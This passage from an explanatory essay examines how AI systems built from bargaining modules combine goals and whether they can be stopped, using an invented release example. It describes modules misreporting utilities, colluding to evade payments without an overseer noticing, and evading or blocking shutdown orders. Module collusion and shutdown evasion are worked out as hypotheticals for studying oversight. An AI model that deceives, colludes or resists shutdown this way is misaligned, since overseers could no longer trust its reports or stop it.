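The default matters even more when every module has a veto. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes course only if no member is worse off. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. If the release modules formed such a committee and their default were to halt, they would all accept any of the three releases. The first release proposed would pass and no later proposal could replace it, so whoever proposed first would choose the release.

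### Why modules misreport

So far the modules have reported their utilities honestly, but a module can often get a better outcome by misreporting them. When the option with the highest sum wins, Guard can report a utility of 8 for a staged release instead of its true 6. This raises the total for a staged release from 17 to 19, above the previous winning total of 18, and Guard gets a true utility of 6 instead of 1.

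Under the Nash solution, Builder can gain by understating how much it likes the compromise, rather than by exaggerating it as Guard did. If Builder falsely claims that a staged release is worth only 2 to it, the product for that outcome falls from 180 to 60. A fast release then wins with a product of 70, and Builder gets 10 instead of 6.

Experiments by Ecoffet and Lehman show how such tactics can prevent compromise between subagents with different goals. They compared variance voting with *Nash voting*, which is named after the Nash equilibrium rather than Nash's bargaining solution. In Nash voting, the subagent for each moral theory has a budget of votes and learns to use it in whatever way best serves that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the system diverts it and harms someone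 else.

In the basic version, the theory with the larger share won under Nash voting regardless of how many people were on the track, because both theories put their whole voting budgets into their preferred action. In a version with three options, Nash voting never chose the middle one, apart from minor artefacts. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without information about which opponent they faced, the system sometimes compromised. Variance voting, which takes each theory's votes directly from its learned values, compromised whenever the two shares were fairly close. These results come from one training run per variant in very small worlds.

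Variance voting works because the designers can read the subagents' values. That is possible for a small learned controller, which stores a number for each action. It is much harder for a language model, whose utilities an overseer would have to infer from what it writes and does.

### Payments that make honesty the best policy

If an overseer cannot read the modules' utilities, charging the modules can remove their incentive to misreport. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* procedure picks the outcome with the highest total reported utility. It then charges each module for the loss its presence causes the others, which is the best total they could have had without it minus the total they actually get.

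| Module | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others under a fast release | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Builder | 12 (full audit) | 8 | 4 |
| Guard | 17 (fast release) | 17 | 0 |
| Budget | 12 (staged release or full audit) | 11 | 1 |

Guard no longer gains by lying. If it claims a utility of 8 for a staged release, that outcome wins, but the others then get 11 instead of 17. Guard pays the difference of 6, which cancels its true utility of 6 and leaves it with 0, whereas an honest claim would have left it with 1.

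Guard's result after payment equals its true utility, plus the total that the others report for the chosen outcome, minus 17. Guard cannot change the 17, which depends only on the others' reports, so it does best when the procedure maximises Guard's true utility plus the others' reports. An honest report from Guard makes the procedure do this, whatever the others report. The same reasoning applies to Builder and Budget, so the procedure is incentive-compatible.

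However, honest reports do not protect Guard any better. The procedure still picks a fast release because it maximises a sum, and the choice of units still affects the result.

It is also vulnerable to a coalition. Suppose Builder claims that a fast release is worth 14 to it, and Budget claims that it is worth 12. Without Builder, a fast release would still win, with a reported total of 13 against 11 for a staged release and 12 for an audit, so Builder pays nothing. Without Budget, a fast release would win by 15 to 12, so Budget also pays nothing. Together they avoid 5 points in payments without changing the outcome.

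Neither module would gain by breaking this deal. When Budget inflates its claim, it removes Builder's payment without changing its own, and Builder can do the same for Budget. An overseer who saw only the reports would find two modules that seemed to place an unusually high value on a fast release.

### What does a payment mean to a module?

The proof that honesty is a module's best strategy assumes that losing a point lowers the module's utility by one point. A firm in a real auction has a reason to avoid losing money, but a language model earns none, so subtracting 4 from Builder's account doesn't penalize it unless something depends on that account.

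Designers can apply the payment during training by deducting it from the module's reward, as the cat feeder does with the charge on bids. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment with the *counterfactual baseline*, a training method that credits a learner by comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. A module that learns to be honest this way may not be honest in decisions unlike those in its training.

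Another option is to give each module a budget of points to spend on influence over many decisions, so that spending more on one decision leaves less for later ones. Ecoffet and Lehman found some evidence that this changes behaviour. They gave their theories a single budget for two trolley problems in a row, with the stakes of the second unknown during the first. The theories used fewer votes on the first problem when it mattered little. Saving votes would have had no benefit if there had been only one decision.

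A limited budget is risky for a safety module, because the procedure takes points from whichever module changes the decision. Suppose a staged release really were worth 8 points to Guard, perhaps because the code was unusually dangerous. Guard would change the decision and lose 6 points. If this happened often, Guard could run out of points just before the worst release. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but do not test, that a theory might create high-stakes situations to use up its rivals' budgets. Builder could do this by submitting a series of alarming proposals that mattered little to its own goals. Taking computing time from Guard instead of points would be no better, because Guard would then be less able to find flaws.

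### What no procedure can do

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 limits how well a designer can combine the preferences of different modules. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet four conditions. It should work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's ranking of A against B should depend only on how individuals rank those two. No individual should be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions.

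The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that uses no chance or payments, under which at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Every such rule either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting its ranking.

A points system can reward misreporting and let an unwanted option change how the group ranks two others. Suppose each module gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. With honest rankings, a fast release gets 7 points, a staged release 6 and a full audit 5. If Guard falsely ranks a staged release first, then an audit, a halt and a fast release, the staged release beats the fast one by 7 to 6, so Guard gains by misreporting. No module's preference between those two options has changed, but the group's ranking of them has flipped because Guard moved a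 halt, which every module honestly ranks last.

Some procedures avoid the limits set by the theorems. Random ballot does so by using chance, and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves by using payments. A majority vote between two options gives no module a reason to lie, but whoever picks the options has much of the power. The modules could also bargain over which procedure to use, but that raises further questions about what their coalition wants.

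In 2006 Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied Arrow's reasoning to *modular reinforcement learning*, in which several learning modules share control of one body or program. Simpkins and Isbell list the argument's five conditions for an arbitrator. It should handle any set of modules, take an action that every module prefers, ignore irrelevant alternatives, make the same choice if one module's values are multiplied by a constant, and not let any one module always get its way. No arbitrator can satisfy all five when there are three or more actions.

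The Nash solution is unaffected by changes of scale and has no dictator, but it doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem because it violates Arrow's version of independence. Its ranking of a fast and a staged release depends on a third outcome, the disagreement point. Moving that point from a halt to the untested release reversed the ranking.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas recommended accepting a "benevolent dictator", an arbitrator module with its own goal that chooses which other module to follow. Simpkins and Isbell built one for their rabbit. The arbitrator earned 1 point when the rabbit found food, 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit avoided the wolf without eating, and 0 when it met the wolf. It learned to follow the wolf-avoidance module when the wolf was near and the food module otherwise. Multiplying the wolf-avoidance module's rewards by ten did no harm, because the arbitrator did not add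 up the modules' values.

This solution brings back a hierarchy, because someone has to write the arbitrator's goal and decide how much food is worth a given risk. The arbitrator also carries out the chosen module's favourite action, so in the release example it could order a fast release or a full audit, but never a staged release.

### Modules that expect to get their way next time

Most systems make a series of decisions, so a module has to estimate where each action will lead. Learning modules often store this estimate as a *Q-value*, the module's expected total future reward if the system takes a given action now. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each subagent learns Q-values from its own reward, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum of Q-values across subagents.

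Whether adding up the subagents' values works depends on what the subagents assume about later actions. Q-learning, a common method, calculates each subagent's values as if the system will always take the action that is best for that subagent. Russell and Zimdars found that this makes the joint choices worse than they could be. With Sarsa, another method, each subagent learns from the actions the whole system actually takes, and the sum leads to the best overall policy.

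Suppose the release modules can also wait a week, which reduces the value of every outcome by 10%. Builder predicts a fast release next week and Guard predicts its audit, so each values waiting at 9, while Budget values it at 6.3. Waiting totals 24.3, compared with 18 for a fast release today. The same calculation applies every week, so the modules wait forever. If they had correctly predicted that a fast release would win next week, waiting would have totalled only 16.2, and the system would have released the code immediately.

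In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call a situation like this an *attractor*. They prove that attractors cannot arise if every action is at least as good for every module as losing a turn. Scheduling jobs can meet this condition, since progress on one job need not undo progress on another. The release example does not meet it, because a fast release today gives Guard 1, while waiting has an expected value of 9.

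Laroche and colleagues' main remedy, like Russell and Zimdars's, is for each module to base its forecasts on what the arbitrator will do. But when each module observes only part of the situation, the modules' estimates may never settle. A safer option is for every module to assume that later actions will be random, which removes attractors but makes the system plan badly for the long term. In a simplified Pac-Man game, Laroche and colleagues found that modules that assumed they would be in control became very unstable once the game included some noise. Modules that predicted the arbitrator's choices scored about as well without noise and also handled noise.

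The mistake is not always serious. Dulberg and colleagues also trained separate learners with a form of Q-learning and added up their Q-values, and their modular agent still outperformed a single network. The learners gave each later step half the weight of the one before, which may have limited the damage, since overestimates of distant rewards counted for little.

Designers can also build priorities into the sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts Russell and Zimdars's method to ranked subtasks, where a lower-ranked subtask affects the choice only among actions that are good enough for those above it. The overseer sets the tolerance for "good enough", which can change the decision. If Guard ranked first in the release example with a tolerance of 4 points, only a staged release and an audit would be close enough to its maximum of 10.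 Builder and Budget would then choose the staged release over the audit by 11 to 4. With a tolerance of 3, only the audit would remain, and with a tolerance of 9, the fast release would win.

### Auctions between modules

An auction for control, like the cat feeder's, doesn't require combining the modules' utilities. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade. Modules bid to act, and each winner pays its bid to the module that won the step before. A module whose action helps later modules therefore earns money even if the final reward comes much later. Eric Baum's 1996 Hayek machine added new modules to such a market and removed those that went broke. Baum also observed that a module's ideal bid equals the long-run reward its action would lead to.

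Chang and colleagues wanted to prove that selfish bidding could serve the system's overall goal. They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This rule, the single-item case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, makes honest bidding the best policy when each bidder knows what winning is worth to it. In their market, that worth depends on later bids, because a winner receives any reward from the environment plus the next winning bid, slightly discounted. Chang and colleagues prove that if every module bids the true long-run value of its action, none can gain by changing its bid alone.

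They also give each module a clone with the same values. The two highest bids are then equal, so each winner pays exactly what the previous winner receives. This prevents market bubbles, in which modules earn money for rewards that never arrive. In a follow-up paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues trained such a market on a three-step task and then changed only the last step. The market adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as a standard method that adjusts the whole policy together.

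All the money in these markets comes from one reward for the whole system, and a losing module's payoff does not depend on what the winner does. The proofs therefore do not apply to Builder, Guard and Budget, because the result affects each module's goal no matter which one is in control.

Suppose the company auctions the right to choose the release, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Guard gets 10 if it wins and 1 if either of the others does, so winning is worth 9 to it. Keeping Guard from winning is worth 8 to Builder and 5 to Budget. If they all bid these amounts, Guard wins, pays 8 and orders a full audit, even though Builder and Budget together lose 13. Each of those two does better if the other pays to beat Guard. If they could pool their bids, they would offer 13, pay Guard's bid of 9 and choose a fast release.

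### A parliament of modules

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord designed their moral parliament, published in 2021, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to trade.

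An overseer could give Builder, Guard and Budget 25 delegates each. If they all voted for their favourites, a fast release would get 50 votes and an audit 25, which gives the same odds as random ballot. The average utilities would be about 7.33 for Builder, 4 for Guard and 5.33 for Budget. If the delegates instead agreed to cast 48 votes for a staged release and 27 for a fast one, the averages would rise to 7.44, 4.2 and 5.72. The staged release, a compromise that random ballot could never pick, would also become the most likely result.

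Assigning seats by weight also means that a module gains nothing by splitting, since its two halves share the same seats. Under other rules, splitting can help. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, a vote's strength is the square root of the points spent on it. A theory with 60% of the points beats one with 40%, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the smaller theory splits into two with 20% each, their combined strength rises to 0.89 and they win.

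The bargain in the release parliament works only if the delegates keep their promises. Once Guard's delegates have moved their votes from an audit to a staged release, Builder and Budget can return to voting for a fast release. If they did, Builder's average would rise to 8.67, while Guard's would fall to 2.67, less than it had before any deal. Guard would be right to refuse the bargain unless the overseer enforces it, for example by having the vote-counting software accept either all the promised votes or none.

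## Does a coalition of modules have goals that a human can know?

Even if the vote-counting software holds Builder, Guard and Budget to their bargain, the release manager still needs to know what the three will pursue together. In a hierarchy, the manager can read the goal written at the top, but a coalition may have no written goal and may later face a choice that nobody has listed.

### One utility function for the whole

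A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 offers a convenient answer. Under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The members and the group must all maximise *expected utility*, which means that each assigns probabilities to the possible results of an action and picks the action with the highest average utility. The members must also agree on the probabilities, and the group must prefer one action to another whenever all its members do.

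If this described the release system, the manager could work out the system's goal from the modules' utilities and three weights. With equal weights, a fast release beats a staged one, 18 to 17. If Guard's weight is 1.5 and the others' are 1, a staged release wins with 20, against 19 for a full audit and 18.5 for a fast release. The manager could also predict how the system would treat a new option, such as a release to employees only, by learning how much each module values it.

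### Two parties and a cake

In 2025 the independent researcher Richard Ngo objected that a weighted sum describes a coalition that real parties would have little reason to join. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If Alice's weight is *w* and she gets a share *x*, the sum is *wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*). This is linear in *x*, so maximizing it gives Alice the whole cake if *w* is above one half and gives Bob the whole cake if *w* is below. At exactly one half, every division gives the same sum, so even a tiny outside incentive could decide who gets the whole cake.

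Alice and Bob might want their coalition to value a fair division, but no choice of weights adds that value. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss is worth only their average. The loser would also have an incentive to break the agreement. And the weighted sum relies on utilities that the parties report themselves, which gives them a reason to lie, as Guard did when it claimed that a staged release was worth 8 to it.

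Critics replied that the all-or-nothing division comes from the assumption that a second slice is worth as much as the first. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, equal weights divide the cake in half, and weights of 2 to 1 in Alice's favor give her 80% of it.

Even parties with linear utilities may gain from an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose a shared budget can buy 12 cakes for the party that is cheaper to serve or 8 for the other, and each party is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget, each gets 6 or 4 cakes, an average of 5. If the cheaper party gets the whole budget, each gets 12 or none, an average of 6. Ngo agreed, but argued that such deals fail once bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Each party has a reason to misstate its costs, and a party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to defect. A friend of Alice's could also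 offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so that more of the shared budget is spent on her.

Another reply is that any efficient merger already maximises expected utility. Each available outcome, including lotteries, can be plotted as a point that shows each member's expected utility. The points form a shape with no dents, and the Pareto-efficient ones lie on its outer edge. For any point on that edge, some set of weights on the members' utilities gives it the highest weighted sum, or at least a tie. If the members want a point on a flat stretch of the edge, they can toss a coin once to decide which utility function to adopt.

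The release example fits this argument. An even lottery between a fast release and a full audit gives Builder an average of 6, Guard 5.5 and Budget 4.5. A staged release gives them 6, 6 and 5, so it lies beyond the line between the other two options, and suitable weights can make it the top choice.

But the argument proves only that weights exist for one overall plan. Modules that bargain separately over each decision may act on different weights each time. For example, when the default changed from a halt to an untested release, the Nash solution moved from a staged release to a fast one. Fixed weights could not produce that change unless the two options were tied under those weights.

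A further reply is that a coalition need not have parts. A single agent can consider what several others would agree on, commit to following that agreement, and act as their coalition would. If so, an overseer who found only one module in the system's design could still be dealing with the combined goals of several agents.

### A procedure in place of a utility function

Ngo's alternative, which he calls *coalitional agency*, describes a coalition as an incentive-compatible procedure rather than a utility function. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob picks a piece, so Alice can secure half by cutting evenly, without trusting anything Bob says. Other simple procedures put each module in charge of one kind of decision, or let one module choose which other module decides.

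Ngo suggests that the members bargain over which procedure to adopt. If they bargained over outcomes, they would have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation. A procedure can also handle situations they did not foresee.

His fuller design uses a different mechanism for each part of a decision. The coalition's beliefs come from a *prediction market*, where traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 point if an event happens. If a share in "this release will cause an outage" costs 0.2 points and Guard puts the probability at 0.5, Guard's expected gain is 0.3 points per share. Its purchases push the price up, and the price serves as the coalition's estimate of the probability.

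Modules choose plans by auction. Because a plan may require control over many actions, they bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect its reward. They vote on values, because later events such as an outage can show which forecast was correct but not which value was. Ngo favours the random ballot used in the moral parliament. The vote gives each outcome a probability, and the coalition can judge a plan by how closely its expected results match those probabilities. But if modules can trade votes, they have a reason to start from extreme positions and demand larger concessions.

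In Ngo's design, an overseer could read the coalition's beliefs from its market prices and its goals from its vote counts. But Ngo concedes that procedures of this kind are hard to design and reason about. A utility maximiser does whatever best serves its goals according to its beliefs, while a procedure may have neither and only turn its members' beliefs and goals into a decision. Ngo hypothesises that bargaining between utility maximisers would often lead to something like his design, whose prices and votes would supply the beliefs and goals that a procedure alone lacks. He calls the work vague and tentative.

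The release manager therefore can't predict next month's vote count well from today's. A better prediction would require working out how the modules will bargain over options they haven't yet seen. The market also needs policing, because a module that can both trade and act could bet on an outage and then cause it.

### Are the parts agents?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has called for a theory of *hierarchical agency*, which would describe agents made of other agents. "Hierarchical" here means that the agents are nested, not that the larger agent commands the smaller ones. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is an agent made of students but has little power over them.

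Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of mathematical object. In much of economics they differ, because the parties are agents while the arrangement they form is a contract or a mechanism. A theory with one kind of object could use the same terms to describe modules inside a system and that system inside a company. It would also let each level have its own beliefs, and goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people understood conflict and cooperation piecemeal, through war, gambling and board games.

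He counts a group as an agent if treating it as though it had beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does, a test he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A simple model shows how a group can fail a test of this kind when its members pass. In the model, a goal can explain a choice only if that choice is the single best one for some combination of beliefs and utilities. Suppose two modules each toss a fair coin to decide what to do, because each believes the other would exploit a predictable choice. A goal can explain each module's choice on its own. But for an agent that controlled both modules, some fixed pair of actions would always be at least as good as tossing coins, so no goal explains the pair's behaviour.

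Sceptics expect the components of near-term AI systems to have different abilities and tendencies, but doubt that calling them agents will explain much. They make the same complaint about models that divide the human mind into subagents. Some capable systems clearly don't need subagents, such as a basic chess engine that searches through moves and scores the resulting positions.

Some sceptics add that, even where a coalition does exist, its modules may cooperate so closely that an overseer could treat the system as having one goal. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small specialised organisms, but it behaves so much like a single animal that people easily mistake it for a jellyfish.

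Ngo answers that the simplest subagents may be very limited. One that picks up a cup might plan only about a second ahead. He also accepts that a perfect planner would look like a unified agent, but argues that an imperfect system benefits from parts that represent the world differently. A rule of thumb may correctly predict that a clever plan will fail, even if it doesn't show, in the planner's terms, which step is faulty.

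Systems differ, so Dennett's test is more useful here than a general verdict. In the cat feeder, knowing which cat a sub-policy serves helps to predict its bids. Copies of one language model with different instructions are a harder case. If Guard's instructions predict its behaviour even in unfamiliar situations, it is useful to treat Guard as an agent with a safety goal. If Guard behaves much like Builder when its instructions don't quite fit the situation, their shared training predicts its behaviour better than that goal does.

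### Influence shifts to the better forecaster

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about probabilities, but modules with different information or training often won't. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who have different beliefs and build one machine to act for both. Critch proves that, to follow a Pareto-efficient plan, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well that party can expect to do. It must also give more weight over time to whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

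*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with another cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

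No fixed weights can produce this plan. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and splits it if her weight is in between. Alice and Bob both expect to do better under the plan, which is a bet on the cake's colour, even though neither cares about the colour itself.

After each observation, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose Builder and Guard start with equal weights, and Budget plays no part. Each week Builder gives an 80% chance that sales will rise, and Guard gives 20%. If sales rise three weeks in a row, Builder's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and Guard's to 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004, so Builder has about 98% of the total.

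| Weeks of rising sales | Builder's weight | Guard's weight | Fast release | Staged release | Full audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 8.2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 9.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 9.9 | 6 | 2.1 |

The last three columns show the weighted sum of the two modules' utilities for each release, assuming that sales do not affect those utilities. At first, a staged release and a full audit tie for the highest sum. After one week, a fast release has the highest sum by a wide margin. Builder gained control of the safety decision by being better at forecasting sales, although it learned nothing about whether the code is safe and neither module's goal changed.

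This is a failure of goal stability even if the modules' designers approved the updating rule at the start, because approving a rule is different from choosing the goal it later produces. The change can also be permanent. In this example, three weeks of falling sales would restore equal weights, but a module that had given zero probability to an event would lose all its influence if that event occurred, and no later success could restore it.

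An observer could easily mistake the shift for learning, since the release system might seem to be discovering that speed matters more than safety. Critch points out that the updating rule has the same form as the one for a single agent that is unsure which of two pairs is right, where each pair combines a description of the world with a goal to pursue. As evidence favours one description, the agent also adopts the goal paired with it. He suggests that this might feel to the agent like finding the answer to a moral question.

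An overseer who knew the starting weights and each module's forecasts could calculate the drift in advance. The overseer could also prevent it by fixing the weights, or limit it by setting a minimum for Guard. If the modules had the same beliefs, their weights would stay constant, and Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's formula would then apply.

Fixing the weights makes the plan less efficient by the modules' own estimates, but an overseer doesn't have to accept those estimates. In the cake example, the bet always gives Alice and Bob a combined utility of 30, while an even split gives them 40. The bet looks better to both only because each expects to win. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, at least one of them would do better on average with the split. An overseer who wants both goals served has good reason to forbid such bets.

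The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but real parties would often learn from each other first. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee fairness or even consent, since a plan that serves only one party can be efficient. Critch notes that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they would get without a deal. Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to keep the contract after its bets are settled. A module that has just lost most of its influence may be unwilling to keep it, so the same promise problem arises as in the release parliament.

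### Pooling modules as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a theory close to what Kulveit asked for. They represent every agent, whether a part or a whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent assigns higher probability to outcomes it favours, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose this measure because language model training rewards a high log-probability for the correct text.

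The theory combines agents by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. This is the same as taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turning the result back into probabilities. Any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because the group's probability for it is then also zero.

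A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. Suppose two modules both strongly favour a staged release.

| Outcome | First module | Second module | Logarithmic pool | Plain average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staged release | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Fast release | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Full audit | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 5.05% |

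With equal weights, each module's expected utility rises from −0.33 on its own to −0.20 in the logarithmic pool. Both gain because the pool nearly rules out the outcome that each regards as almost unacceptable. Under a plain average, which is the same as following one module picked at random, each module's expected utility falls to −0.56. Lee and colleagues prove that plain averaging can never make some members better off without making another worse off.

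They also prove that two agents can't both gain when there are only two possible outcomes. If one agent gives a release a 60% chance and the other gives it 90%, pooling them with equal weights gives 79%. The first agent gains because the group is more confident than that agent in the outcome it favours, and the second loses because the group is less confident. If the agents favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain in some groups, but in others at least one agent loses no matter which positive weights the group uses.

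The modules in the example "gained" only in the sense that the pool made more certain a staged release that both already favoured. They did not trade concessions, so the example has little bearing on Builder and Guard, whose favourite outcomes differ.

A result about the reverse process, splitting a whole into parts, is more troubling for an overseer. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different subagents as one likes. In the proof, one chooses all the subagents but the last freely, then calculates the last so that pooling them all gives the original agent.

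Suppose an overseer sees that a system chooses a fast release 50% of the time, a staged release 30% and a full audit 20%. Two modules pooled with equal weight can produce these figures in very different ways.

| Possible pair | Fast release | Staged release | Full audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A mild supporter of speed | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| A module with no preference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
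| | | | |
| A strong supporter of speed | 76.7% | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| A module that prefers an audit | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Only the second pair contains a conflict, but the two pairs' combined behaviour is identical. The overseer can therefore know how each pair behaves in this situation without knowing which goals produced that behaviour. This matters if the situation changes, because removing one module from each pair would leave very different systems. The overseer would have to inspect or test the modules separately to tell the pairs apart.

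A module gains no influence over the pool by splitting into parts that share its weight and together reproduce its probabilities, as with seats in the moral parliament. However, a module can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. For example, if one part of Guard looked for common flaws and another looked for rare ones, a deal could benefit Guard overall but harm the search for rare flaws.

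### Suppressing an unwanted component

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. They call the helpful component Luigi and its antagonist Waluigi, after two video-game characters. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, to protect its other abilities. If training raises Luigi's weight but the limit prevents the whole system from changing to match, either components opposed to Luigi must gain weight to offset the increase, or other components aligned with it must lose some.

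They propose first bringing out the unwanted component, Waluigi, for example by training the model to produce the harmful outcomes, and then suppressing it. They prove that, for the same small amount of change, this can reduce the probability of harmful outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This is because each component provides a direction in which developers can adjust the system, and bringing out Waluigi adds a new one. If the old directions allow a reduction of 3 units and the new one, at right angles to them, would allow 4, using both allows √(3² + 4²) = 5.

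The proof shows that an extra means of control helps if the system didn't already have it and it affects the harmful outcomes. It does not show that a real network lacks such a means, since training can adjust the network's internal parameters directly, not only the weights of a few components, and so may already be able to move the system in the same way. The calculation also covers only small changes, while training a model to misbehave may cause large ones.

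Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for directions in a mathematical model, which need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network. A developer who wanted to use the method would first have to find such a component, then check that suppressing it worked outside the tests used to find it. The comparison also leaves out the risk during the first stage, when the developer has deliberately made the system more likely to cause harm.

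## Can the whole system be stopped or corrected?

An overseer who can't predict what a group of modules will pursue can still limit the damage if the group stops on command. Most goals give an agent a reason not to stop, because it can't pursue them once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite this incentive. They considered a single agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements as five conditions. Modules that each meet all five conditions can still form a system that doesn't meet them, as the following invented cases show.

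| Condition on a single agent | How a system of compliant modules can fail |
|---|---|
| It shuts down when someone presses its button | The orchestrator gives a stopped module's work to a new module |
| It does not prevent the press | Builder leaves its own button alone but blocks the one that would stop Budget |
| It does not cause the press | Guard triggers Builder's button to end a release it dislikes |
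| Any agents it creates are corrigible too | Builder writes a helper's code and Budget pays to run it, so neither has created it alone |
| Otherwise it pursues its goal | Guard obeys a stop order that never reaches Builder, which releases unchecked code |

Each condition concerns one agent and its own button. None covers what an agent does to another agent's button or what several agents produce together, so meeting the conditions for every module doesn't guarantee that the whole system can be stopped. Conversely, if the overseer controls the computers, a system can be stopped even though one of its modules would resist.

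*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) attributes a broader list of conditions to Soares and colleagues, including a tendency to repair broken safety measures. Builder, Guard and Budget might all tolerate a stop button but leave it unrepaired if it breaks, because none of them has repairing it as a subgoal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), said that no proposal had yet met every condition, even for a single agent.

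### Sending a stop order down a hierarchy

A stop order can get lost at a handoff like any other instruction. If each link passes it on 98% of the time and there are five links, it reaches the last module about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

That figure is for one module, and the overseer needs all of them to stop. The hierarchy that reaches 625 modules in four handoffs has 780 links. If each link fails independently 2% of the time, nearly 50 modules will miss the stop order on average, and the chance that every module receives it is about one in seven million.

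Repetition helps a great deal if the failures are random. When each superior sends the order twice, a link fails only 0.04% of the time, and five links in a row succeed 99.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if a module defers every stop order until it has finished its task.

Another remedy would be to give each module a permission to run that expires every minute unless the overseer renews it. A broken link would then halt the modules below it instead of leaving them running. The drawback is that modules would sometimes stop unnecessarily. With five links that are each 98% reliable, about one renewal in ten would fail.

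Modules that create further modules make a system harder to stop, which is why the fourth condition, on agents that an agent creates, matters so much here. A helper that starts just after the stop order goes out may never receive it, and the overseer may not know that the helper exists. A helper that does receive the order must also comply with it. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on the tendency to comply, a helper five generations down has it about 90% of the time.

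### Goals that pass corrigibility on

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. In its example, a software agent crosses a grid to reach a target and must pass a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer bans refusals, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent goes out of its way to trigger requests.

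The recipe starts by letting the agent refuse requests at no cost, which sounds like the opposite of what a designer would want. But an agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests, so the detour loses its point. The designer then changes what the agent earns. Each action now earns the value it would have had under the old goal if the agent refused every request, plus a small bonus if the agent actually accepts them. Here are some invented values, with a bonus of 1:

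| Action | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
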